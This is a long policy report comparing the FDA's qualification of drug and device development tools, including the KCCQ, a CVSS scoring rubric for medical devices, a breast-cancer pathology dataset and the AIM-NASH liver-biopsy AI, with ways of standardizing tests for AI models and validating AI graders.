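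Different reviewers can also reach different conclusions about the same measure. Public qualification should prevent this, but two centers of one agency examined the KCCQ publicly and still disagreed. Because both published their conclusions, anyone can compare the two statements and see that the disagreement concerns evidence of change, which further studies could settle. If two review divisions disagreed in confidential meetings with two companies, there would be no public record to compare.

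A company that relies on private advice may also find out late that reviewers have rejected its measure. Friends of Cancer Research notes that the FDA's early advice reflects the agency's thinking at the time and may change as evidence accumulates. By the time reviewers see the final application, the company has already paid for its main trial and cannot choose another primary endpoint. Qualification moves the debate over the measure earlier, but reviewers may still limit the role of a qualified measure, as the developer of aclidinium with formoterol found.

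The two routes seem to depend on each other more than this comparison suggests. The device center counted the KCCQ's long history in device trials as evidence when it qualified the questionnaire. The myeloma analyses were possible because many companies had already recorded MRD as a secondary or exploratory endpoint, increasingly using the standard definitions an international working group published in 2016. Companies studying their own drugs had together produced the data for a decision that applied beyond any single drug.

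### Agreeing on tests for one AI model

The AI counterpart of product-specific acceptance is an agreement about the tests for a single model. The developer and an evaluator, who may work for an outside organization or a government institute, choose the tests before the model's release. The developer then describes the tests and their results in a document called a system card.

This has the same advantages of speed and fit as in medicine. Suppose a new model can operate laboratory software that earlier models could not use. The evaluator can write tasks with that software within weeks, while a public test that a regulator qualified two years earlier would probably not include the software. The evaluator can also adapt the prompts and tools to bring out the model's full ability, and can keep the questions secret.

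The main loss is comparability, because a reader of two system cards cannot tell which model is more dangerous if each developer agreed on different tasks with a different evaluator. A shared category name does not help much, since Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Even one developer's successive models may be hard to compare if the tests change with each release. Outsiders also cannot check a secret test, and they may never learn which tests the developer considered and dropped.

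FDA reviewers can refuse to approve a drug if they find its endpoint unconvincing, but an outside evaluator may depend on the AI developer for access to the model and have no say over its release. If the evaluator and developer agree that a test is adequate, that does not mean a regulator has accepted it. A closer counterpart to product-specific acceptance would need an official reviewer who could reject the proposed tests and delay the release until the developer provided better evidence.

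A regulator could let developers and evaluators design their own tests but also require them to run a small common set, with the same test versions, prompts and scoring rules each time. Developers would report those results for every model, including models they decided not to release, and would give the regulator any sensitive details in confidence. After a few years there would be comparable results from many models, as there were MRD results from many myeloma trials.

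Pooled system cards would still lack the outcome data that helped make the myeloma analyses useful. The myeloma trials had recorded how long patients went without their cancer getting worse, so researchers could check whether effects on MRD predicted that outcome. The cards would show how models scored and whether the tests agreed with one another, but not whether the scores predicted harm. The regulator would also need data on outcomes outside the tests, from sources such as incident reports, misuse that developers detect after release, or uplift trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without the model's help.

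In the meantime, a regulator could follow the example of accelerated approval and rely provisionally on a plausible test, if the developer had already begun a study to confirm the test and the regulator could restrict the model if the study failed. This would work for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model) anyone can download, because the regulator could not recall the copies.

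## Device tools: a cybersecurity scoring rubric and test sets for medical AI

The FDA's device center qualified the KCCQ more than two years before the drug center did. The device center also qualifies tools that measure products instead of patients. One is a material that imitates human tissue, for testing ultrasound devices. Another is a computer model of a woman's body that predicts how much a metal rod in the thigh will heat up during an MRI scan. AI evaluations also measure products, so the device program is in some ways a closer precedent than the drug programs.

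### How the device program works

The FDA issued guidance on medical device development tools in August 2017 and revised it in July 2023. The guidance describes three categories of tool. The FDA's web page for the program, *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*, adds a fourth for tools that don't fit the others. The page listed 21 qualified tools in March 2026, and Chen (2026), in *FDA Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*, also counted 21 in late July.

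| Category | Qualified tools | Earliest and latest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical assessment model (a laboratory, animal or computer test) | 9 | July 2019, February 2026 | Material that imitates tissue |
| Clinical outcome assessment | 8 | October 2017, November 2024 | KCCQ |
| Biomarker test | 3 | March 2019, January 2026 | Apple's record of a wearer's irregular heartbeats |
| Other | 1 | March 2024 | Database of lethal heart rhythms |

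Applicants make two submissions for a device tool, compared with three for a drug tool. In the proposal phase, they describe the tool, its context of use and the studies they plan to run. They also state how they will measure the tool's performance and what result would be good enough. The FDA aims to answer in about 90 days. In the qualification phase, they submit their results. The FDA checks these against the criteria in the accepted proposal and weighs the tool's advantages against its limitations. The guidance sets no deadline for this phase.

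The program's legal basis is weaker than section 507. The device guidance cites no comparable statute and "does not establish any rights for any person". It says reviewers "should" accept a qualified tool without reconfirming its suitability, and it defines "should" as a recommendation, not a requirement.

The FDA also publishes less about device tools than about drug tools. Once it has the developer's written permission, it posts a summary of the evidence for each device tool it qualifies, along with the context of use, the tool's advantages and limitations, and the developer's contact details. Unlike the drug program, the device program does not commit to publishing anything about pending or refused proposals. But it is better suited to a test that has to stay secret, because the developer decides who gets access to the tool and on what terms.

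### A rubric for scoring security flaws

Companies often rate security flaws in their software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is maintained by FIRST, an association of security teams. An analyst chooses a value for each of eight elements, such as whether an attacker can reach the device over a network and how badly an attack would compromise the device's data. A formula then converts the list of choices, called a vector, to a score from 0 to 10.

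Analysts often score the same security flaw in a medical device differently. The FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* compares the scoring vectors that two US government services, the National Vulnerability Database and ICS-CERT, published for the same flaws in medical devices. Only about 37% of the vectors were identical.

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, wrote a rubric to make the scoring more consistent. For each element, the analyst answers a series of questions, and the answers suggest which value to choose. If the analyst doesn't know an answer, the rubric assigns the worst case. It also flags answers that suggest a danger to patients, so the analyst can consider a separate safety analysis.

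MITRE applied to the FDA on November 14, 2017, and the FDA qualified the rubric on October 20, 2020. It was the seventh device tool to be qualified, though RAPS had reported that it was on course to be the third. The context of use covers urgent public disclosures of flaws in devices already on the market. Manufacturers must use version 0.12.04 of the rubric with version 3.0 of CVSS, and they should always publish the vector with the score.

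MITRE tested the rubric with four manufacturers, who used it to score seven real flaws and seven hypothetical ones. The first two made infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into the body. The FDA then asked whether the rubric would work for other devices, so MITRE added two manufacturers whose products included imaging machines, heart implants and dialysis machines.

The FDA's summary gives old and new scores for six flaws that manufacturers had scored before. Three kept their severity rating, two dropped a level and one rose a level. The last one's score rose from 5.3 to 8.0 because the rubric's questions led the team to consider effects on data that it had overlooked. Participants always thought the rubric's score was more accurate, but they were judging their own work, and MITRE reported no comparison with an outside measure, such as later attacks.

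MITRE tested consistency by having two teams at one manufacturer score the same flaws independently, but it had results for only three flaws. The severity ratings matched each time, and the FDA reported that each pair of vectors differed by one element. In one case, however, the summary lists identical vectors with scores of 7.5 and 8.3. Identical vectors should have the same score, so one of the entries is probably a misprint. Readers can catch such an error only if they have the vector, which is a good reason to require its publication.

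The FDA called the data "thin" but noted that there were few flaws to study. Security advisories had disclosed only 152 in medical devices between October 2013 and August 2019. The evidence for the rubric is far weaker than that for hip bone density, but the FDA also relies on the rubric for much less. Experts who disagree with a published score can examine its vector and challenge a specific choice.

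**A use the FDA declined to qualify.** Manufacturers had already started to use the rubric in applications to sell new devices. They scored a hypothetical flaw, described a fix and scored the flaw again to show that the risk had fallen. The FDA declined to qualify the rubric for this use. A lower score doesn't show that a device's defenses are sufficient, and the agency worried that the scores would distract reviewers from that question. An AI developer could similarly show that safeguards lower a model's score on a misuse test, even if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

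The FDA also excluded chained attacks, in which an attacker exploits several flaws in turn, because there is no accepted way to combine the scores of individual flaws. AI testers have the same problem when they test the steps of a dangerous task separately and want to know whether a model could complete the whole task.

**New versions of CVSS.** FIRST released version 3.1 in June 2019, 16 months before the FDA qualified the rubric for use with version 3.0. In November 2023, FIRST released version 4.0, which dropped one of the eight elements, "scope", for which the rubric has its own questions. The qualification apparently has not changed. The change record in MITRE's *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (2019) shows one revision after the version submitted to the FDA, which added links a week after qualification. In March 2026, the FDA's list still had only the 2020 entry.

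MITRE could ask the FDA to modify the context of use, and the FDA may re-evaluate a tool if the basis for its qualification has changed. But the guidance doesn't require either of them to act when an underlying standard changes. Until one of them acts, a manufacturer that scores a flaw with CVSS 4.0 is outside the qualified use.

### A pathology test set for medical AI

*A Pathologist-Annotated Dataset for Validating Artificial Intelligence* (Dudgeon, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes a project to build a test set for software that reads images of breast cancer. Several of the researchers worked at the FDA's device center, and the team planned to seek qualification for the finished dataset.

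In some breast cancers, immune cells gather in the supporting tissue around the tumor. The share of that tissue's area they cover, called their density, helps doctors predict how the patient will do. Pathologists estimate this density by eye. The researchers imagined an algorithm that would estimate it from a scanned slide, within regions that a pathologist had marked.

This implies a narrow context of use. A developer could use the dataset to show how accurately its software estimates the density of these immune cells in marked regions of breast cancer biopsies, on slides prepared with a standard stain. The dataset would not show whether the software can find the tumor or read slides from other organs.

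In a pilot study, the team used 64 slides from one hospital in Brussels, with 10 marked regions on each. Nineteen pathologists judged whether each region was suitable and, if so, estimated the density. They worked at a microscope or with one of two online viewers. The team planned to base the final dataset on the microscope readings because it can map those readings onto an image from any scanner.

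The pathologists made 1,645 evaluations, an average of about 2.6 per region, although the target was five. The results revealed several problems:

- The pathologists' estimates varied notably, and the dataset had no other source of correct answers. An algorithm that disagreed with one pathologist might agree with another.
- Regions on the same slide tended to have similar densities, so 10 regions from one patient provide less information than 10 regions from different patients.
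- Many slides had few immune cells, so an algorithm could do fairly well by always giving a low estimate.
- The slides came without the patients' age, race or cancer stage, so nobody could check whether an algorithm worked equally well for different groups.

The team planned to improve its sampling and to use statistical methods that account for differences between pathologists and similarities between regions of the same slide. AI evaluations can have the same problems, for example when experts disagree about the right answer or when dozens of questions are variations on one scenario.

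**Access to the test data.** Dudgeon and colleagues recommend that developers not see the validation data before the study. A developer with the slides and the pathologists' estimates could adjust its algorithm until its results matched those estimates. This would raise the algorithm's score, but it might be no better at reading slides from other patients.

The researchers also intended to share the dataset, which they hoped would become a "high-value public resource". Sharing it conflicts with using it as a test, because a developer that has the slides and answers can no longer take the test blind, even with a new version of its algorithm. An independent organization could instead keep the data and run each developer's software on it. The device program would allow this, since the FDA publishes only a summary of the tool.

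The test also assumes that the algorithm is locked, meaning that the developer won't change it between testing and release. If the algorithm keeps learning after release, the score applies to a version that is no longer in use.

The dataset was not among the 21 tools on the FDA's list in March 2026. It is unclear from the list whether the team is still collecting data, has applied without success or has given up. But the FDA is willing to qualify datasets. In March 2024 it qualified the database of lethal heart rhythms developed by the University of California, San Francisco.

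### The "board exam" for generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the device center released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is not even draft guidance and proposes no change in policy, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The term "board exam" comes from a trade press article, DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), and refers to the exams doctors take to become certified.

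The pathology algorithm receives a slide and returns a number. A generative device might receive any question a patient can think of and answer it differently each time, so a manufacturer can't test every input. The FDA notes that nobody tests medical students on every case they might see either. It suggests testing a sample of the device's abilities and then checking how it performs in practice.

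Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) is a detailed summary by a consultancy that helps companies win FDA clearance. It lists 10 elements that the exam could draw from, depending on the device's use and risk.

| Group | What the exam would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies; staying within the device's role; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering and analyzing information; calculations such as doses; communication |
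| Generalizability | Consistent answers when the question is repeated or reworded; equal performance for different groups of patients |
| Acting with tools | Planning safely, noticing tool errors and getting human approval before irreversible steps |

The FDA would penalize excessive caution as well as recklessness. A device would do badly if it sent every patient to the emergency room or refused reasonable requests.

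The FDA suggests comparing many devices' performance with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The panel is probably the stricter standard, because its members can correct one another's mistakes. The FDA also asks whether the comparison should be with generalists or specialists. If a doctor will use the device, the relevant measure may be how well the two perform together.

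**After the exam.** Manufacturers would then provide evidence from real or realistic care. The FDA describes five approaches, which expose patients to increasing risk:

1. Run the device on past patients' data.
2. Run it alongside real care but hide its output from doctors.
3. Have it interact with trained actors.
4. Have clinicians judge its answers in real cases.
5. Conduct a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

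Most AI benchmarks, as Bean and colleagues found, have no such comparison with realistic conditions.

How much evidence a manufacturer needs would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm an error could cause. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on adjusting insulin is high-risk even though the patient makes the final decision. The FDA applies much the same logic in its draft guidance on AI in drug development.

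The FDA also recognizes that public benchmarks may be contaminated (the model has trained on the questions), saturated (most models get nearly everything right) or unrepresentative. It wants graders, including AI models used as graders, to be independent of the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model.

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating risk by independence and consequence but asks the FDA to refine the framework and exclude software that isn't legally a medical device. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access or discourage investment.

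Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the FDA as considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. This idea attracted Innolitics most. The firm supports it because a study before release covers only one version of the model, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The trade would also save the firm's clients money before they have any revenue. The drawback is that patients would be using the device when those failures appeared.

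The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found that the agency did not appear to have authorized any. Innolitics counts one, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

### Which comes closest to a qualified AI evaluation

The pathology dataset is the tool most similar in form to an AI evaluation, because it is a fixed set of problems with expert answers that any developer could use to show how well its software performs. The rubric helps people rate a flaw they have already found. But the FDA has actually qualified the rubric, so it offers better evidence of how a regulator handles versions, limits and misuse.

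The board exam is the most similar in subject, because it would test systems that accept open-ended requests. The FDA couldn't qualify it yet, since each manufacturer might write its own questions. Innolitics believes the FDA is open to shared benchmarks, which would give reviewers comparable scores. A common exam with fixed questions, grading rules and passing scores would be much closer to a qualified tool.

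All three depend on knowing what a product is for. The manufacturer of the pathology algorithm states one intended use, which determines the relevant slides, the correct output and the experts to compare the algorithm with. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, since it may edit a letter, write software and answer questions about viruses. The FDA avoids this problem by proposing to test "the final user-facing device", with its own instructions and safeguards, instead of the foundation model (the general-purpose model on which the device runs). A regulator deciding whether a company may release the foundation model can't do the same, because other companies will build many of the products later.

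The incentives also differ. A medical device maker wants a high score and will try to bring out the software's best performance. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score helps the developer, and careless elicitation (the prompting, tools and training that bring out a model's full ability) can make a dangerous model look safe. Matching human experts also has different consequences. A diagnostic device that matches the median specialist may be good enough to sell, but a model that matches the median virologist at a dangerous laboratory task may need more safeguards.

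A regulator would therefore have to include in the context of use the information that a medical device manufacturer gives in its statement of intended use. The context of use would specify one kind of harm, the class of models, the tools and safeguards in place during the test, and the decision that depends on the score.

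## The first AI tool the FDA qualified, for reading liver biopsies

The breast cancer dataset was meant for testing software that reads slides, and the FDA has also qualified software of that kind. On December 8, 2025, the FDA (2025) announced that it had qualified AIM-NASH, which scores liver biopsies in drug trials, and called it the first AI drug development tool to qualify. PathAI, the Boston company that developed it, sent the FDA a letter of intent in April 2020. PathAI went through the biomarker program, probably because ISTAND did not open until seven months after that letter.

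The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, had already qualified the tool. Its drug committee adopted the decision on February 27, 2025. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the evidence in detail.

### Why the trials need better scores

In metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring, which can lead to liver failure or cancer. Doctors used to call the disease NASH, which is where the tool's name comes from.

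Trials of MASH drugs depend on biopsies. A pathologist examines stained slices of liver under a microscope and gives four scores:

- fat (steatosis), from 0 to 3
- inflammation, from 0 to 3
- ballooning, or swelling of damaged liver cells, from 0 to 2
- scarring (fibrosis), from 0 to 4, where 4 is cirrhosis

The first three add up to an activity score. Many trials admit only patients with an activity score of at least 4 and moderate or advanced scarring. They later count how many patients have improved, for example by one stage of scarring. A one-point error can therefore lead a trial to admit the wrong patient or count a treatment failure as a success.

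Such errors are common. In a 2020 study of 678 biopsies that EMA cites, pathologists agreed on the stage of scarring only 51% of the time. EMA suspected this study was a worst case, but other studies also found poor to moderate agreement on inflammation and ballooning. Trials often use two pathologists for each biopsy and a third to settle disagreements, which takes time and money.

### How AIM-NASH produces a score

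PathAI built the software in two stages. First, 76 pathologists marked features on biopsy images, and a neural network learned from their 116,346 annotations to label each pixel as a feature such as fat or scar tissue. A second network then learned from 10 pathologists' scores to convert the labeled images into the four scores. Some pathologists consistently score higher than others, so the network estimated each one's bias during training and leaves that bias out when it scores new slides.

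During a trial, a pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks for signs of other diseases and reviews the AI scores. The pathologist accepts a score that is within one point of their own judgment. If the difference is two points or more, they reject the score and a second pathologist reads the slide. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

A pathologist who disagrees with AIM-NASH by one point still signs off on its score, even though trials count a one-point drop in scarring as an improvement. The software therefore has more influence than the word "aid" suggests. In the main validation study, pathologists disagreed by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in less than 2%.

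### What the validation studies found

PathAI tested the algorithm first alone and then with pathologists. In both tests, the reference standard was the judgment of two expert liver pathologists, with a third to break ties.

The study of the algorithm alone used 607 biopsy samples from three drug trials. To test repeatability, one laboratory scanned slides from about 145 of the samples on three different days with the same scanner. AIM-NASH gave the same score 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. When three laboratories scanned the slides on their own scanners, agreement fell to between 85% and 91%. PathAI wanted to show agreement above 85%, but across laboratories the result was statistically convincing only for ballooning. The algorithm was still more consistent than the pathologists in the study, who agreed with one another 45% to 70% of the time.

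PathAI (2025) advertises the algorithm as "100% repeatable". This seems to refer to a separate test in which the company ran the software five times and got identical scores. Even if the software is perfectly consistent, the slides and scans it receives vary.

The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three trials. Eight pathologists scored them unaided, with at least three readings per biopsy, and six expert pathologists scored them with AIM-NASH. PathAI compared both groups' scores with the reference panel's using a weighted kappa, which counts close scores as partial agreement. To succeed, the assisted readings needed a kappa no more than 0.1 below that of the unaided readings, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

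| Feature | Unaided kappa | Kappa with AIM-NASH | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.00 (-0.03 to 0.04) |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) |
| Scarring | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.01 (-0.03 to 0.04) |

AIM-NASH clearly improved scoring of inflammation and ballooning, the two features pathologists find hardest, and made almost no difference to the others. The EMA called the assisted readings superior on those two features. The FDA said more cautiously that assisted readings agreed with the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' readings did.

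The pathologist's review added little accuracy. When PathAI analyzed the algorithm's unreviewed scores, each kappa was within 0.02 of the kappa for the reviewed scores. Under the FDA's draft guidance on AI models, an independent check counts in a model's favor, but a reviewer who rarely changes the score provides much less protection.

PathAI also had several pathologists use AIM-NASH on the same 79 slides. They agreed almost perfectly, with kappas above 0.9, while some pairs of unaided pathologists agreed no better than chance. But much of the aided pathologists' agreement probably came from accepting the same AI score, so it doesn't show that the score was right.

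EMA pointed out that a kappa doesn't show whether a tool tends to score too high or too low, and it asked PathAI for more detail. The most important result concerned patients with stage 2 or 3 scarring, whom many trials try to enroll. Assisted readings correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of these patients than unaided readings did, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the other patients. Trials that use AIM-NASH are therefore likely to classify more patients as stage 2 or 3. The study also included few mild cases, and less than 1% of the biopsies had no scarring.

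PathAI used the algorithm alone to rescore biopsies from finished trials. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the AI scores showed a statistically significant benefit that the pathologists' scores had not. In a trial of semaglutide, the AI scores showed a clearer relationship between dose and benefit, but the lower doses looked less effective than they had before. The EMA found it reassuring that results changed in both directions. However, the comparison can't show whether pegbelfermin really helped, because a statistically significant result isn't necessarily a more accurate one.

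Evidence about patients' later health would be more persuasive than agreement with other pathologists. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* reports that the algorithm's continuous scores predicted how long patients with advanced scarring lived without their disease progressing, but the regulators qualified the tool for the standard whole-number scores.

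### Two regulators, two contexts of use

PathAI originally wanted more from the FDA, describing the scores as a "surrogate endpoint" in the title of its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)*. The FDA instead qualified AIM-NASH to help pathologists produce the scores that trials already use, so the agency did not have to decide whether the scores predict patient outcomes.

In Europe, companies may use AIM-NASH in phase 2 and phase 3 trials to choose patients and to judge primary or secondary endpoints based on biopsies. EMA specified that the software assists a "single central pathologist", who accepts or rejects each score. EMA expects this pathologist and the software to replace the usual panel of three. The context of use does not cover judging progression to cirrhosis as a trial's final endpoint.

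The American context of use is similar. It covers enrollment in phase 2 and phase 3 trials and the assessment of primary and secondary endpoints for accelerated approval, according to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*. The FDA holds pathologists "fully responsible for final interpretation". Fierce Biotech notes that the agency has not cleared the tool for diagnosing patients outside trials.

Companies can now use AIM-NASH without submitting the validation data again. ConsultantLive reports that a planned trial of the MASH drug pemvidutide will use it. But the algorithm runs on PathAI's own platform, so companies relying on the qualification have to get the tool from PathAI. By contrast, any laboratory with a suitable test can measure GLDH.

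### What PathAI may not change

EMA qualified a whole procedure that includes the software. Laboratories must preserve the tissue in formalin and embed it in paraffin. They use one stain (hematoxylin and eosin) for fat, inflammation and ballooning, and another (Masson's trichrome) for scarring. They must scan the slides at 40x magnification on one scanner model, the Aperio AT2, and a qualified liver pathologist must review the results.

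The software is locked, and PathAI records each model's exact design and numerical weights under unique identifiers. Users can look up the version on a help screen, according to the tool's user manual (PathAI, 2023).

Although the software is locked, it has needed occasional fixes. PathAI moved from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 between two of its early tests, and later released versions 1.2.1, 1.3.1 and 1.4. It classified all these changes as low-risk, in some cases after rerunning the software on a limited number of slides, and EMA agreed.

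EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so each drug company that used AIM-NASH must document any further changes to the tool, even minor ones, in its application to sell the drug. A major change, such as adding a substantial amount of training data, requires new validation and may require PathAI to have the tool qualified again. EMA also worried that minor changes could add up to a major one. These rules are sensible, but they leave drug companies with some of the work that qualification was supposed to save them.

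Performance can also drift while the software stays the same, for example because laboratories change their methods or trials enroll different patients. In the 607-sample study, one trial's slides were faded and several years old, and scores for scarring on those slides were less consistent across laboratories. PathAI plans to monitor how often pathologists disagree with the software by one or two points and to compare some of the software's scores with those of an expert panel. EMA considers detecting and managing drift in AI tools an unsolved problem.

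### When one AI model grades another

AIM-NASH uses AI to measure liver tissue, whereas an evaluation of a frontier model measures the AI itself. Liver tissue doesn't adapt to the way pathologists score it, but a developer can train a model to do well on a particular test.

But many evaluations also use AI as an instrument. If a model writes thousands of long answers, experts may not have time to mark them all, so testers give a second model the question, the answer and a marking scheme, and ask it for a score. This grader does much the same job as AIM-NASH, and its mistakes become errors in the evaluation.

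A 2026 comparison of benchmarks by Desai and colleagues suggests that scores depend partly on whether an AI model does the grading. The FDA wants graders of generative AI devices to be independent of the developer, but an independent grader could still be inaccurate.

A regulator could require much the same validation for a grader as for AIM-NASH, starting with its agreement with experts. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 answers for dangerous laboratory advice, and an expert panel finds it in 50. A grader that marked every answer as safe would agree with the panel 95% of the time without detecting any of the dangerous ones, and its kappa would be 0. The regulator should therefore ask separately how often the grader catches dangerous answers and how often it clears safe ones. It should also compare the grader with individual experts, because they may disagree with each other.

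Testers could measure repeatability by having the grader mark the same answers several times. They should then change details that shouldn't affect the marks, such as an answer's layout or the wording of the instructions. This is like moving a slide to another laboratory's scanner, which affected AIM-NASH's scores even though rerunning the software did not.

The version of the grader can also affect the results. Suppose a developer tests a model in March and its successor in September, and the supplier updates the grader in between. If the successor appears safer, the improvement might come entirely from the new grader. The testers could check by having both versions of the grader mark the March answers. The evaluation's context of use should name the grader's version, its instructions and the marking scheme, and the testers should keep a set of expert-marked answers for checking any replacement.

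A grader can also become less accurate without changing. Newer models may write longer or more persuasive answers than those in the original validation study, and the grader may more often accept a wrong answer that sounds expert. Testers would have to keep sending new answers to human experts, as PathAI plans to do with new biopsies. The experts should mark these answers before seeing the grader's scores, because otherwise they may agree with the scores only because they saw them first.

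## How long qualification has taken, and why

PathAI sent the FDA its letter of intent in April 2020, and the FDA qualified the company's tool in December 2025, five years and eight months later. Most applicants have waited longer. The FDA aims to review the three submissions in 3, 6 and 10 months, for a total of 19 months, not counting the time the applicant needs between submissions.

### Twenty qualified tools

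By January 1, 2026, the FDA had qualified 20 drug development tools, roughly one a year since it set up its biomarker program in 2007. FDA (2026) gives the count for each program:

| Program | In development | Letter accepted | Plan accepted | Qualified in 2025 | Qualified to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers | 63 | 53 | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Clinical outcome assessments | 67 | 57 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
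| Animal models | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ISTAND | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 151 | 129 | 22 | 4 | 20 |

ISTAND, the program for new kinds of tool, qualified no tools in its first five years. About 85% of all projects in development did not yet have an accepted plan. The FDA classifies each project by the last submission it accepted, so a project whose plan is waiting for review still counts as at the letter stage.

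Four tools in one year was a clear improvement, as the FDA had not qualified a biomarker since 2018. The count does not include the name of the outcome assessment qualified in 2025, and the FDA's own list of qualified assessments still has only the earlier seven. AgencyIQ, a regulatory news service, reported in *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* that the number of qualified biomarkers was still 11 in May 2026.

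*Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's record on biomarkers. As of July 1, 2025, the agency's database listed 99 biomarker projects, of which it had accepted 61. Of those 61, 30 were still at the letter-of-intent stage and only eight had qualified. Five of the 61 were for surrogate endpoints, and none of those five had qualified.

Yang and colleagues found that seven of the 86 clinical outcome assessments in the program by October 2024 had qualified. The FDA had rejected another at the final stage, up to nine years after its developers applied, even though the staged reviews are supposed to reveal serious problems early. The developers of all seven qualified assessments had applied before the Cures Act of December 2016, so no assessment had gone from application to qualification in almost eight years under the new law.

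The published counts contain some errors. Collins and colleagues say that FDA qualified seven of the eight biomarkers before the Cures Act. But FDA's *21st Century Cures Act Report Regarding the Qualification Process under Section 507*, which covers the law's first five years, lists two that qualified afterwards, one for malaria vaccine studies and one for kidney injury. The report also omits the KCCQ, which the agency qualified in April 2020.

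### When the tools qualified in 2025 entered the program

For qualified biomarkers, the FDA's database gives only the qualification date, so Collins and colleagues could not calculate how long any of them took to qualify. The applicants' submissions and the FDA's letters contain some of the missing dates for the three biomarkers qualified in 2025.

| Biomarker | Entered the program | Qualified | Time taken |
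|---|---|---|---|
| Hip bone density | 2016 or earlier | December 2025 | About nine years or more |
| GLDH | Probably 2016 or earlier | November 2025 | Probably about nine years or more |
| AIM-NASH | April 2020 | December 2025 | 5 years 8 months |

FNIH's 2016 submission on bone density already described the project as a "legacy" one, begun under the FDA's older process. C-Path's 2018 submission on GLDH was a transition summary, and Collins and colleagues explain that the transition was for projects begun before 2017. AIM-NASH is therefore probably the only one of the three that started under the Cures Act.

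FDA review took up roughly 34 of the 90 months between GLDH's transition summary and its qualification. C-Path used most of the rest to write its plan and run its studies.

Yang and colleagues report that outcome assessments took an average of six years to qualify. This average covers only six tools, because the date on which EXACT entered the program is unclear. The fastest was the KCCQ, which took 4.3 years even though it was already widely used and Spertus had published it 15 years before he applied. The slowest were a pair of asthma diaries, which took 8.4 years.

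### How long each stage takes

Both studies also timed the separate stages. The number of projects behind each figure is in brackets.

| Stage | FDA's target | Biomarkers, median | Outcome assessments, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews the letter | 3 months | 6 months (43) | 3.6 months (38) |
| Applicant prepares the plan | None | 32 months (16) | Not reported |
| FDA reviews the plan | 6 months | 14 months (13) | 8.4 months (10) |
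| FDA reviews the full package | 10 months | No data | 12.5 months (5) |

Sources disagree about the target for reviewing a plan. Collins and colleagues describe their 14-month median as seven months over the target, which implies a seven-month target, and Friends of Cancer Research repeats the figure. The FDA's 2020 guidance, Yang and colleagues, and AgencyIQ all give the target as six months, which puts the median eight months over.

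Biomarker reviews look slower than reviews of outcome assessments partly because the two studies measure review time from different dates. Collins and colleagues count from the day the applicant submits. Yang and colleagues count from the day the FDA declares the submission complete enough to review, and they report the completeness check separately. That check took an average of 27 days for letters and 76 days for plans. Including it brings the average for outcome assessments to about 4.5 months for a letter and 11 months for a plan. The FDA's targets apply to complete submissions, so Yang and colleagues' method is the fairer test of whether the agency met them, although applicants also have to wait through the completeness check.

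Review times also varied widely around the average. The FDA finished six of the 10 plan reviews for outcome assessments on time, but the fastest took two months and the slowest took 23. A drug company that wants to use a new measure in a trial may find such variation harder to plan for than a review that always takes a year.

The FDA took longer to review biomarker letters after it published its targets in November 2020. The median review time was 5.1 months for the 31 letters submitted before then and 13.4 months for the 12 submitted afterwards. The median for recent letters could easily change as more are added, but so far there is no sign that publishing targets made reviews faster.

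The three biomarker medians add up to 52 months, but this sum is not a reliable estimate of how long a typical project takes to get its plan accepted. The medians come from different groups of projects, and a project that is slow at one stage may be quick at the next. The median of 32 months for preparing a plan also leaves out every project that has not submitted one, including any that have already spent longer than that on it.

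The data also don't clearly separate the applicant's time from the FDA's. When the FDA refused a plan and the applicant tried again, Collins and colleagues used the dates of the last attempt, so the months the FDA spent on the first attempt would count as the applicant's preparation. The samples are small too. Together, the two studies have review times for 23 plans, whereas the FDA received 51 in the first five years of the Cures Act alone.

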